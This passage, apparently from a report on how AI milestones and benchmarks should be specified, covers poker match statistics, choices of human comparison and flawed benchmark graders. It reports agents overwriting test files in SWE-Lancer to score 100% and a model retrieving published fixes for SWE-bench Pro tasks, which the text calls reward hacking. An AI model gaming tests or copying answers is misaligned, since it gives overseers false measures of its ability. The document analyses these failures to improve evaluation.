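By chip count, GPT-5.4 beat one of the strongest poker programs in the world, but after the correction it had clearly lost. Claude Opus 4.6 also won 20.94 in actual chips, but its corrected result was −20.35.

According to Provost and colleagues, the method reduces the standard deviation to about a third of its original value, so a match needs about a tenth as many hands for the same precision. To use it, the judge must know how likely at least one player was to take each action with each possible hand. Brown and Sandholm could not say which of their professionals had played best because people, unlike programs, can't supply those probabilities.

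### How many hands are enough

Pluribus's result in the main experiment was 48/25 = 1.92 standard errors above zero. Brown and Sandholm reported a *p*-value of 0.028, meaning that a program with no advantage would do at least this well about 2.8% of the time, which is below the usual limit of 5%. They used a one-tailed test, which counts only lucky results in the program's favour. A two-tailed test also counts equally extreme losses and gives a *p*-value of about 0.055, slightly above the limit. The corresponding 95% confidence interval runs from −1 to 97.

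The one-tailed test is reasonable if the only question is whether Pluribus wins. But here the choice of test determines whether the result counts as significant, so a specification should name the test before anyone plays. The second experiment had a one-tailed *p*-value of 0.014, and combining the two experiments gives a two-tailed value of about 0.004, so luck is unlikely to explain both results together. Against Ferguson alone, however, the advantage was not significant.

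The match was too short for its purpose. Even if Pluribus's true advantage was exactly 48, a repeat of the 10,000 hands would pass a two-tailed test only about half the time. Researchers usually aim for 80%, which they call 80% power. The number of hands required is

*n* = ((1.96 + 0.84) × *σ* / *d*)²

where *σ* is the standard deviation of a single hand and *d* is the true advantage. A standard error of 25 over 10,000 hands implies that *σ* is 25 × √10,000 = 2,500. With *d* = 48, the answer is about 21,000 hands. Without the luck correction, it would be roughly 210,000. At the pace of the 2019 match, that is the difference between about 26 days and more than eight months.

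Even 21,000 hands may be too few, because 48 is only an estimate of the advantage. If the true advantage is half that, the match needs four times as many hands, or about 85,000. In 2015, the program Claudico played 80,000 hands of two-player poker against four professionals. It lost by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands, which professionals consider a huge margin, but the result was still only on the edge of statistical significance.

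The length of the match must also be fixed in advance. If a team may stop whenever it is ahead, it will eventually be able to stop with a win, even if its program has no advantage.

### Language models at the table

Pluribus can only play poker. When people say in 2026 that "AI" can or can't win at poker, they often mean general language models, for which the evidence is much less favourable.

GTO Wizard, which runs a poker training platform, built its benchmark around its own program. Provost and colleagues gave each model a description of the hand and no tools. The best model, GPT-5.3 at its highest reasoning setting, lost 16 big blinds per 100 hands. GPT-4o lost 64.9, slightly more than the 64.6 lost by a program that folds whenever it can and so loses only its forced bets. The models also made elementary mistakes. GPT-5.3 misread about 2% of its hands, for example by treating two cards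 of different suits as if they were the same suit.

The ranking among the leading models is less certain than it looks in the main results table, which mixes two kinds of error margin. For the GPT-5 models, the margin is the standard deviation given in the appendix. For the others, it is about twice their standard deviation. GPT-5.3 has a listed margin of 3 and Claude Opus 4.6 has 8.6, but their standard deviations are 3.04 and 4.39. When the same measure is used for every model, the gap between first and fifth is about one standard error, so any of the five could be the best. All five clearly lost to GTO Wizard AI.

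It is less clear how the models would do against people. Provost and colleagues call GTO Wizard AI superhuman, but their evidence is that it beat another program, Slumbot, by 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands. They give no results against human players. A model that loses to GTO Wizard AI might still beat many people. On the other hand, the benchmark misses an important weakness. Human professionals would punish a model for being predictable, but GTO Wizard AI doesn't, because it doesn't adapt to its opponents. Similarly, someone who always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors will break even against an opponent who chooses at random.

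The result also depends on what the author counts as the system. *PokerSkill* (May 2026) gives language models poker guidance without any training or help from a poker solver. It reports that GPT-5.5 lost 13.2 big blinds per 100 hands to GTO Wizard AI with an ordinary prompt and 5.7 with the guidance. Claude Opus 4.7 lost 17.0 and 8.7, respectively. Both models still lost, but the guidance roughly halved their losses without changing them.

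In October 2025, nine language models also played each other for five days at PokerBattle.ai. It was a cash game, although TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament* calls it a tournament. According to van der Hoeven's *LLMs Sit Down at the Poker Table*, each model had $100,000 and bought in for $2,000, or 100 big blinds, at four nine-player tables. OpenAI's o3 won $36,691 over 3,799 hands. Claude Sonnet 4.5 won $33,641 and Grok won $28,796, according to SweetSoftPillow's *AI Poker Tournament Results*.

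The gap between first and second place was $3,050, or 4 big blinds per 100 hands. The Pluribus match gives a rough idea of how much of that could be luck. Its corrected standard deviation was 2.5 big blinds per hand. The correction reduced the number of hands needed tenfold, so without it the standard deviation would be about 7.9. Over 3,799 hands, the gap between two equally good players would then have a standard error of about 18 big blinds per 100 hands, and they would finish at least 4 apart about four times in five. If the true gap between o3 and Claude were 4 big blinds per 100 hands, it would take about 600,000 hands to show that o3 was better.

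The evidence that o3 was better than the table as a whole is stronger. o3 won 48 big blinds per 100 hands, nearly four standard errors above zero on the same assumption about spread. The assumed spread may be too low, because stacks could grow, and Gemini committed 500 big blinds in one hand. If the true spread were twice as large, o3's profit would also fall just short of significance. Much of the money came from one very weak player, Llama 4, which lost its whole $100,000. Van der Hoeven reports that the other models changed their play to get into hands with it. Victoria Livschitz, a poker player who analysed the data, also considers 3,800 hands too few for firm conclusions.

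In February 2026, Kaggle, a platform for data science competitions, held a knockout of two-player matches among the top eight models on its poker leaderboard, with the final on 4 February (Kelly, 2026, *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*). A knockout is a weak test of which model is best, because a model with a 60% chance of winning each match has only a 22% chance of winning the three in a row needed for the title. The announcement gives neither the number of hands in a match nor the margin that would count as convincing. Testing a win against chance requires the number of hands and the actual margin. The leaderboard is a separate result, and its leader may not be the knockout champion.

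Vals AI's *Poker Agent* (2025) shows how noisy short games are. Seventeen models played 20,000 hands in 100-hand games at ten-player tables. The model that finished first in one seating arrangement was eliminated early in another. To reduce the effect of luck, Vals AI replayed the same decks with the players in different seats, and sometimes replaced a model with a new one that played the same cards. This method requires no knowledge of any player's strategy, so in some respects it suits language models better than AIVAT does. However, the replayed games still diverge as players make different decisions.

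Better statistics can't settle what the measure should be. *Poker Arena*, a 2026 project, had seven models play 50 sessions of 1,000 hands and also scored them on nine aspects of strategy, such as bet sizing. Claude Opus 4.6 won $15,730 in chips and finished first in 14 sessions, but came fifth on the average strategy score. If all seven models were equally good, a particular model would have about a 0.9% chance of finishing first at least 14 times, and the chance that at least one of the seven would do so is about 6%. The second figure is more relevant when the winner is picked out after the results are known.

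### Verdicts and a rewritten task

The table applies the main readings of "AI can win at poker" to this evidence.

| Reading | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A program beats professionals at two-player no-limit hold'em | Brown and Sandholm count this as achieved, citing the program Libratus's 2017 matches | Done |
| A program beats professionals at a six-player table, chip for chip | Pluribus won in both experiments | Done, though the main match was short |
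| A program plays full-table tournaments well enough to be a favourite over professionals | Pluribus played six-player hands without a tournament's eliminations and prizes | Not shown |
| One program plays every World Series variant that well | The matches above all used hold'em | Not shown |
| A program wins a World Series event | None of these matches was a World Series event | Not shown |
| A general language model beats a leading poker program | GPT-5.5 lost to GTO Wizard AI, with and without guidance | Not done as of May 2026 |
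| A general language model beats professionals | The models above played programs and each other | Not shown |

The 2023 verdict that the poker task was done is therefore reasonable for a reader who takes the entry to mean skill at a six-player table, but premature for one who takes it to mean the Main Event.

The version below keeps the skill reading and gives it a threshold.

| Field | Rewritten poker task |
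|---|---|
| System | One program, which may be built only for poker. The team submits it before the match and cannot change it afterwards. It may adapt to its opponents, but nobody advises it during play. |
| Conditions and permitted resources | No-limit Texas hold'em, played online at a table of nine. Before each hand, the judges draw a stack size at random between 15 and 200 big blinds and give it to every player. The program has 60 seconds for each decision. |
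| Opponent or human comparison | Eight professionals at a time, from a pool of at least 20. Each has made an overall profit across at least 500 recorded tournaments. They use fixed aliases, may not discuss hands during the match and share a prize fund according to their results. |
| Measure | Big blinds won per 100 hands, corrected with AIVAT. The judges fix the value estimates before the match. |
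| Threshold | The whole of the two-tailed 95% confidence interval lies above zero. |
| Number of attempts | One match of 22,000 hands, which nobody may end early. A team may enter once a year, and the judges publish every result. |
| Judge and evidence | Two statisticians and a tournament director, none with ties to the team. They need a record of every hand and the program's probabilities for each action with each hand it could have held. A program that cannot supply the probabilities plays 220,000 hands and receives no correction. |

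The condition for opponents is stricter than the one for Pluribus's opponents, who qualified by having won $1 million. Every finalist in the 2026 Main Event was guaranteed that much, including the optician, who had previously won $133,689 in tournaments. A record of 500 tournaments is much harder to get by luck.

If results varied as much from hand to hand as in the 2019 match, a program with Pluribus's measured advantage would pass about 81% of the time. A program with half that advantage would usually fail, even though it is better than its opponents. One with no advantage would pass about 2.5% of the time, but its chance of passing at least once in ten yearly attempts would be 22%, so the judges should publish the failures too. Deeper stacks would probably make the results more variable, so a trial match between programs should come first, and the judges may have to increase the number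 of hands.

The match would be expensive. Paying eight people to play 22,000 hands each would cost $176,000 at $1 per hand, the average rate Brown and Sandholm paid professionals in their main experiment. The match also leaves out eliminations and prizes, so it doesn't fully test tournament skill.

An author who cares about the event itself could write "finish first in the World Series Main Event by 2036, with one entry a year". This is clear enough if the organisers let a machine play. But a program ten times as likely to win as the average entrant would have only about a 1% chance of winning in those ten years, so a failure would be almost no evidence of how well it plays.

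## Choosing the human comparison

The rewritten race task compares a robot with a world record, and the rewritten poker task compares a program with a pool of professionals. These are demanding standards, because record holders and profitable professionals are much better than most people. Other tasks on the 2016 list have much lower standards. A system that transcribes speech better than a typical person may still do it worse than a professional transcriber, so whether it succeeds can depend on which people it is compared with.

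### Eight kinds of people

AI Impacts used at least eight kinds of human comparison in its 32 entries.

| Comparison | Example | What matching it would show | What a test needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best players | Go, StarCraft II, Angry Birds | Performance near the human limit | A few people whose time is scarce, and a rule for who they are |
| Professional game testers | All Atari games | Skill that comes from paid practice | Testers with a known amount of practice on each game |
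| The median clothing store employee | Folding laundry | The machine does as well as half the people in the job | A random sample of employees |
| A typical human | Transcribing accented speech in a noisy place | Ordinary ability without special training | A sample of the public, and a rule on hearing and native language |
| A novice | A randomly selected computer game | Fast learning | People who have never played that game |
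| A bilingual person unskilled at translation | Most kinds of text in popular languages | What fluency alone makes possible | Bilingual people for each pair of languages, and someone to judge the translations |
| An expert with internet access | Factual questions | Finding and weighing information | An expert for each topic, and a list of permitted tools |
| A team of experts | A newly discovered language | What specialists can do together | Several specialists, and a language that none of them knows |

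Testing with skilled players doesn't necessarily cost more than testing with novices. The best players are expensive, but a ranking identifies them and a handful may be enough. Novices are easy to find, but they gain experience with the game by taking part, so the judge needs new ones for each repeat of the test.

Two Atari entries show how much the comparison matters. One requires a system to outperform professional testers on every game, and the other requires it to outperform novices on half the games after 20 minutes of play. AI Impacts noted that an early Atari program had already beaten the testers on 47% of the games, but only after hundreds of hours of training. The program had done almost half of what the first entry requires, but its result doesn't show whether a system could meet the second entry's 20-minute limit.

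Some entries also use people as judges. One requires a recording that an expert listener can't distinguish from a voice actor's. The voice actor sets the standard and the listener applies it, so a specification has to define both.

"Typical" is the vaguest of these terms, and researchers have tried to replace it in newer definitions of artificial general intelligence. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) compares an AI with "a well-educated adult" but doesn't specify how much education is enough. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, proposes a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. A researcher can recruit people by that rule, although the sample would still differ from country to country.

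### The best StarCraft players

StarCraft II is a video game in which players gather resources, build bases and fight each other in real time. Under the 2016 entry, a system succeeds if it beats "the best human Starcraft 2 players" at least half the time, given a video of the screen.

In December 2018, DeepMind's program AlphaStar won five games against TLO, a professional, and then five against MaNa, a higher-ranked player. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, points out that TLO was not playing the side he specialises in. In January 2019, MaNa won a game against a modified version of the program. AlphaStar then played anonymously on the game's European servers. According to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*, it finished in the top 0.15% of 90,000 players, or roughly the best 135. The article's subheading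 makes an exception for "the very best humans", so the "top human players" in its headline do not include them.

Two forecasting questions about StarCraft 2 had different outcomes depending on the opponent they named. Metaculus' *When will an AI system score an impressive defeat* asked about a win over a professional, and it resolved on 24 January 2019, the day DeepMind announced its results. *When will an AI defeat one of the top-10 StarCraft 2 players?* (SynthBioWpnsKill1GHum2050, 2019) closed on 30 November 2023 without a qualifying win.

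In the 2016 wording of the StarCraft task, "the best" could mean professionals in general or only the very best players. An assessor who scored the survey's forecasts in February 2023 first marked the task as done because AlphaStar had won more than half its games against professionals. A reader objected that it had never beaten the absolute champions on equal terms. The assessor decided that "the best" should probably mean the very best and changed his verdict to "not done", though no new match had taken place.

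A program can easily meet one reading and fail the other. Suppose its Elo rating (a chess scale for predicting results) is 100 points above the average professional's and 100 points below the champion's. It would win about 64% of its games against the average professional and 36% against the champion. The plural "players" doesn't settle which reading is meant, because it could refer to each of the best players separately or all of them together.

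The comparison depends on the conditions of play as well as the choice of players. AlphaStar received a list of units and their attributes instead of video, and in the ten games it won against TLO and MaNa, it could see every visible part of the map at once. Korzekwa therefore treated the 2016 task as unresolved in 2019. A judge who applied the video condition strictly would never have marked the task as done, whichever players count as the best.

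Speed is harder to compare. In their second game, AlphaStar averaged 180 actions per minute and MaNa averaged 270, but Korzekwa found that many of MaNa's fastest actions only switched between groups of units without giving them new orders. AlphaStar saved its fastest play for combat. Its lowest combat peak in any win was nearly 500 actions per minute, measured over five seconds. Korzekwa saw a professional win a game with a combat peak of 215 and could not confidently identify any professional who exceeded 450. A limit on average speed would therefore have missed AlphaStar's important advantage, which was its speed in combat.

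### Two human scores on the same puzzles

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of coloured-grid puzzles. The test-taker sees a few examples of a grid before and after some change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. ARC Prize (2025), the foundation behind the puzzles, listed two human scores when it launched them. The average test-taker scored 60%, while a "human panel" scored 100% because at least two people had solved each puzzle within two attempts.

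The scores are compatible. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) gives an average of about nine or ten people per puzzle. If ten people each have a 60% chance of solving a puzzle, independently of one another, the probability that at least two of them solve it is

1 − 0.4¹⁰ − 10 × 0.6 × 0.4⁹ ≈ 0.998

So by this rule, a group of ordinary people would solve 99.8% of the puzzles, even though none of them would be expected to solve more than 60%. An AI that scores 85%, the level ARC Prize required for its 2025 grand prize, would beat the average person by 25 percentage points and fall about 15 short of the group. A report could accurately call that result better or worse than humans, depending on which comparison it uses.

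The panel's score also depends on its size. Under the same assumptions, and counting a puzzle as solved if at least two members solve it, a panel of four would score 82% and a panel of five would score 91%. The AI with 85% would beat the panel of four and lose to the panel of five.

Real puzzles are not equally hard, so people's results are not independent. Nearly everyone may fail a confusing puzzle, for example. ARC Prize dealt with this by removing every puzzle that fewer than two people had solved, so the 100% follows from the selection rule. Some very hard puzzles will have stayed in the set by chance. If only a tenth of people can solve a puzzle, there is about a 26% chance that at least two of ten people will solve it.

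This makes the panel score a good measure of whether people can solve the puzzles at all. *H-ARC* (2024) took the same approach with the earlier ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. About ten people recruited online tried each puzzle, with three attempts each, and 98.8% of the puzzles were solved by at least one person and over 90% by at least three. But a panel score is a poor measure of how well any one person does, because different people solve different puzzles.

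ARC Prize's launch table listed human panel scores of 98% for ARC-AGI-1 and 100% for ARC-AGI-2, as if people found the newer puzzles slightly easier. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, consider them harder for people. They also report that two individuals had scored 97% and 98% on the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. The 98% in the table therefore seems to be one person's score, while the 100% is not any single person's. Listing both on the panel's line made this difference easy to miss.

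Even the average human score depends on how it is calculated. Chollet and colleagues report that people solved 62% of all attempted test grids, including those from puzzles the team later dropped. They also report 66% for attempted grids and 75% when they average by puzzle. An AI that scored 70% would be above two of those averages and below the third.

### The conditions of the comparison

Burnell and colleagues want people and AI systems to have the same instructions, response format and tools. In practice, something usually differs, and the difference can favour either side.

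The ARC-AGI-2 participants received $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each puzzle they solved, which gave them a reason to abandon hard puzzles for easier ones. Chollet and colleagues counted any puzzle viewed for more than five seconds as an attempt, so skipping one after that counted as a failure. The 60% success rate may therefore understate what the same people could have done with a fixed set of puzzles and no time limit. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* calls this the difference between performance and competence. The same distinction applies to a model that fails because of an awkward answer format.

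**Practice.** *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems choose and design experiments, recruited 24 people with research experience related to their tasks and paid each of them to study the field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. This made them a much stronger comparison than experts seeing the topic for the first time. MaNa had less opportunity to prepare because DeepMind used a different version of AlphaStar in each game, so he could not learn an opponent's habits in one game and exploit them in the next.

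**Tools.** In 2016, "an expert with internet access" meant someone with a search engine. That expert can now also ask a language model, so testing whether an AI beats the expert may partly compare the AI with itself. *TasteVal* gave its experts and the AI systems the same coding model and the same compute and time limits, but did not let the experts use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

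**Sample size.** The number of people tested limits how strong a claim the results can support. If a system outscores all of five randomly chosen people, that is reasonable evidence that it is above the median, because a system exactly at the median would do so only 3% of the time. To show at the usual 5% significance level that a system is above the 99th percentile, it would have to outscore all of 299 randomly chosen people. At ARC Prize's lowest attendance fee, testing five people would cost $575, and testing 299 would cost over $34,000.

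"The best person in the sample" is an even less stable standard, because it rises as the sample grows. *TasteVal* uses the best attempt from at least two experts on each task. An AI as good as a randomly chosen expert would beat the better of two experts a third of the time and the best of three a quarter of the time. Burnell and colleagues prefer percentiles partly because it is hard to quantify the uncertainty of a maximum. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* has since replaced the second-best player with the median player as the baseline for scores.

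METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, rates them by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured as the time a person needs. METR (2026) reported that it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks in its set that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. In the previous version, it had measured times for 6 of 14 such tasks, so the measured share fell from 43% to 16% just as models became able to do longer tasks. The update also revised the human times for 26 tasks.

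Measured times also need interpretation. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses the geometric mean time of successful attempts as a task's length. If one person finishes in 4 hours, another in 16 and a third gives up, the task counts as 8 hours long. METR thinks its times probably overstate what an expert would need, because the participants know less about the context than someone doing similar work in a regular job. Overstated times make an AI that completes the tasks look more capable.

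METR gives little weight to how often people succeeded because it considers their incentive to finish long tasks too weak. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that people's success rates, though imperfect, are a better standard than a fixed rate, because requiring an AI to succeed half the time on a very long task may hold it to a higher standard than people met. That criticism is fair, but if people failed because they stopped trying, their success rate is too low a standard.

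### What to report

Many benchmarks have no human comparison. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of benchmark papers, found a human comparison in 146 papers and none in 305. Cowley, Natter and colleagues wrote in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (2022) that machine learning lacked an agreed way to evaluate people for such comparisons.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI models, gives a usable checklist. For a human baseline, a report should include:

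- how many people took part, what their qualifications were and how the researchers recruited them
- their results, and any differences between their test and the AI's
- the conditions of the test, including the resources they could use
- a reason for the choice of summary score, if it is neither the mean nor the measure used for the AI

The checklist's last item would have drawn attention to the difference between ARC-AGI-2's panel score and an AI's score. The checklist lets a reader see whether "experts" means two doctoral students or fifty specialists, though it can't make a weak comparison strong.

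### Choosing a group, or doing without one

An author can choose the comparison in five steps.

1. Decide what the result should show. The median worker suits a claim about a job, a representative sample suits a claim about general ability, and top performers suit a claim about human limits. A panel can show whether the task is possible for people.
2. Define the group by something a stranger can check, such as a ranking on a given date, a licence or years of paid work.
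3. Choose one summary score and apply it to both sides. If the AI gets one average, don't compare it with the best of ten people.
4. Fix the time, tools, attempts, practice and pay, and list the differences that will remain.
5. Work out how many people the claim requires. If that is too many, make a weaker claim.

For StarCraft, this could produce a match against the ten highest-ranked players on a stated date, with 20 games against each. The program would receive only the video, and the number of actions it could take in any five seconds would be limited. It would pass if it won at least 113 of the 200 games. A program with a 50% chance of winning each game would pass about 4% of the time, and one with a 60% chance would pass about 86% of the time. A program could pass and still lose to the champion, so an author who cares about the champion should specify a match against that one player.

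Some tasks don't need a human comparison. One task on the 2016 list is for a robot to assemble any LEGO set from its instructions, and a judge can inspect the finished model without timing a person on the same set. An absolute standard is also better when the result has to reach a certain quality however well people perform. The phone banking entry compares a system with human operators, so the task becomes easier if banks train their staff badly. Setting a maximum rate of wrong answers would avoid this problem.

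An absolute standard does not show whether AI has overtaken people, and its author has to justify the required score. *STREAM (ChemBio)* allows a report to omit a human baseline if it explains why a comparison would be inappropriate or infeasible and offers another reference point. A few competent people should still try the task, because if none of them can reach the required score, the instructions or the grader may be at fault.

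## Making the instructions and the grader agree

When competent people fail a task they should be able to do, it may be because the task defines success twice. A benchmark item does this in the instructions, which the model reads, and in the grader, which the model usually doesn't see. Authors intend the two to agree, but only the grader affects the score, so a model can follow the instructions perfectly and get no credit because the grader checks for something else.

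SWE-bench, the larger set of software faults from which SWE-bench Verified was drawn, shows how this happens. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), each item's instructions are a fault report, and the grader is a set of tests that came with the original repair. The model receives the report and the unrepaired code, and its change to the code, called a patch, must pass every test. But programmers write such tests to check their own repair, and another correct repair may look different.

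### Two kinds of validity

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) defines two kinds of validity. Task validity means that an agent can do a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test, so an impossible task or a shortcut violates it. Outcome validity means that the grader reports a pass if and only if the agent did the task. It fails when the grader marks correct work as failed (a false rejection) or failed work as correct (a false acceptance).

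Zhu and colleagues collected 17 widely used benchmarks for AI agents, drew up a checklist and applied it in detail to ten of them. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had weaknesses in how they reported results. The ten were not a random sample, so the figures are weak evidence about benchmarks in general, but the ten include several that leading AI companies use.

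One of the ten was τ-bench, in which an agent handles customer requests. In 38% of its airline tasks, the customer wants something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse. The grader checks that the booking database hasn't changed. An agent that returns empty responses passes these checks and scores 38%, while an agent based on GPT-4o scored 35%. The grader could instead require the agent to tell the customer why the request is impossible.

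Other flaws were worse, and some lowered scores. In SWE-Lancer, agents could overwrite the test files and score 100% without doing the work. A grader that is correct when published can also become wrong later. In OSWorld, 13 of 46 Chrome tasks no longer worked because websites had changed since the benchmark's release. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this lowered one agent's score on those tasks by 28 percentage points.

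### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove the faulty items from SWE-bench. Three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems. According to *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026), they rated, among other things, whether the tests might reject valid solutions. OpenAI kept 500 problems and called the set SWE-bench Verified.

By February 2026, the best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models. It selected the 138 problems that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 82 (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details of the code that weren't in the instructions. In another 26, the tests checked for extra functions that the instructions didn't include. The other 7 had different faults.

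One of the 49 comes from pylint, a program that checks Python code. A user asked for its diagram tool to show the types that programmers declare for their variables. The tests import `get_annotation`, a function that the original repair introduced but the user's request doesn't mention. A model that writes a good repair but gives the function another name fails before the tests check its diagrams.

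A task from sympy, a mathematics program, has the second fault. The original repair fixed three bugs in one function, and the tests cover all three, but the instructions describe only one. OpenAI found that models often fixed that bug and then failed on the other two.

The 59.4% is a share of the 138 problems OpenAI audited, not of all of SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI audited only problems that o3 often failed, and bad tests are one reason for failing. The 82 flawed problems are 16.4% of all 500 in the benchmark. This is a minimum, because the audit did not cover the other 362. Those are unlikely to include problems whose tests reject most correct repairs, since o3 solved them consistently. But tests that accept bad repairs make a problem look easy, so an audit of difficult problems will tend to miss them.

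*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* gives evidence of that fault too. It describes SWE-ABS, a tool that adds tests for code that the original tests never ran. The added tests rejected about 20% of the previously accepted patches from the top 30 entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. Some of the rejected patches may have been correct, since a new test can also be too strict.

The 2024 review had missed the flaws in all 82 problems, so three engineers per problem were not enough. The flaws also meant that a pass could depend on what a model had seen in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a new option called `edit_only`, which the instructions didn't clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django, the software in question, had added this option in about version 4.1, which it had learned from its training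 data.

### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. In July 2026 it withdrew that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken.

An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks by examining the instructions, the tests and models' attempts. OpenAI then reviewed those tasks in two ways. In one, AI agents that could run the code investigated each task several times, and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). In the other, five engineers reviewed each task and found 249 (34.1%). Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true number could be higher.

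Most of the faults were of four types. Some tests were too strict, and others covered too little and let incomplete repairs pass. Some instructions left out requirements that a reader could not reasonably infer, and others pointed models towards the wrong behaviour.

Other audits of SWE-bench Pro have produced very different numbers. An independent audit of the whole set, reported in the blog post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a revised version of the benchmark, repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks.

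| Audit | What it counted | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* | Unsolvable tasks | 15–24% |
| OpenAI, agents and a researcher | Broken tasks | 27.4% |
| OpenAI, engineers | Broken tasks | 34.1% |
| *SWE-Bench Pro V2* | Tasks repaired or removed | 66% |

The figures differ partly because the auditors counted different things. A task whose instructions copy details from the solution is worth repairing, but models can pass it, so it belongs in a count of tasks that need repair and not in a count of unsolvable ones. Auditors have to define "broken" before they start, just as task writers have to define "win".

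### How models passed broken tasks

Scores on SWE-bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, it seems no model should score above 70%.

A score of 80.3% means about 587 passes. With 30% of the tasks broken, about 512 are sound, so a model with this score must have passed at least 75 broken tasks, about a third of them, even if it passed every sound one.

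Tests that covered too little made some tasks easier and probably account for some of those passes, but too few tasks had this fault to explain the score. By the engineers' count, 482 tasks were sound, so a model with 587 passes must have passed at least 105 broken ones. The engineers chose insufficient tests as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks. Even if the model passed all 69, at least 36 of its passes came from tasks with other faults. Using the agents' lower counts, that minimum is 26.

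A strict test can also pass some correct solutions. A model might choose the name `get_annotation` because it is obvious, or because similar functions in the program have similar names. So a broken task may be unfair but still solvable. If only 15–24% of tasks are unsolvable, the highest possible score is between 76% and 85%, a range that includes 80.3%.

A third explanation is that models looked up the answers. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes tests at Cursor, a company that makes coding software. An AI auditor read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum effort setting and concluded that in 63% of the successful ones, the model had retrieved the published fix, usually from the web and sometimes from the project's stored history. Cursor then removed the history, blocked most internet access and ran the benchmark again. Opus 4.8's score fell from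 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point.

Retrieval added a lot to some scores, but Opus 4.8 still scored above 70% without it. Retrieved repairs accounted for about 55% of all tasks (63% of 87.1%), yet the model's score fell only 14 points when it lost internet access, which suggests that it could have solved most of the problems it looked up. Some of the remaining passes may still depend on known repairs, because blocking the internet cannot remove what a model remembers from training. The block may also have removed some legitimate help, such as online documentation.

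The most likely answer combines all three explanations. Retrieval matters most for the highest scores. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions. But the apparent limit of 70% was wrong from the start, because it was based on the assumption that broken tasks can't be passed.

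### Errors in a mathematical answer key

Mathematics tasks can contain errors too, even though a question can have one correct answer and nobody has to guess the name of a function. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems that expert mathematicians wrote and checked. A model submits a short program that returns its answer. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that an update on 12 June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

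Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark, corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338 of the original 350. In Tier 4, the hardest group, it corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7. A month earlier, a notice on Epoch's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* had said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, but the final share after human review was higher.

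Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical". Scores rose across the board after the update, which suggests that the old version had often rejected correct answers. The ranking of the models stayed similar, so the old FrontierMath scores probably didn't mislead people choosing between two models, but they understated how much difficult mathematics AI could do.

### Correcting a score for grader errors

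A simple formula shows how grader errors affect a score. Let *p* be the true success rate, *a* the false rejection rate (the share of correct attempts that the grader fails) and *b* the false acceptance rate (the share of failed attempts that it passes). Then

observed score = *p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*b*

The first part is the share of attempts that are correct and pass, and the second is the share that are incorrect but pass. With *p* = 0.80, *a* = 0.15 and *b* = 0.05, these are 0.68 and 0.01, so a model that succeeds on 80% of attempts gets an observed score of 0.69.

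If the observed score is *s*, the true success rate is

*p* = (*s* − *b*) / (1 − *a* − *b*)

In the example, this gives (0.69 − 0.05) / 0.80 = 0.80. The formula works as long as *a* and *b* add up to less than 1. Scores can only range from *b*, for a model that always fails, to 1 − *a* (85% here), for one that always succeeds.

The difference between two models shrinks by the same factor, 1 − *a* − *b*. In the example, a true lead of 10 points appears as 8, but the order doesn't change. This fits what happened with FrontierMath. The order is only sure to stay the same if the grader makes errors at the same rate for both models. When SWE-ABS added its tests to SWE-bench Verified, all 30 of the leading entries changed rank. Small changes can reorder entries with similar scores, but equal error rates would have kept them in the same order.

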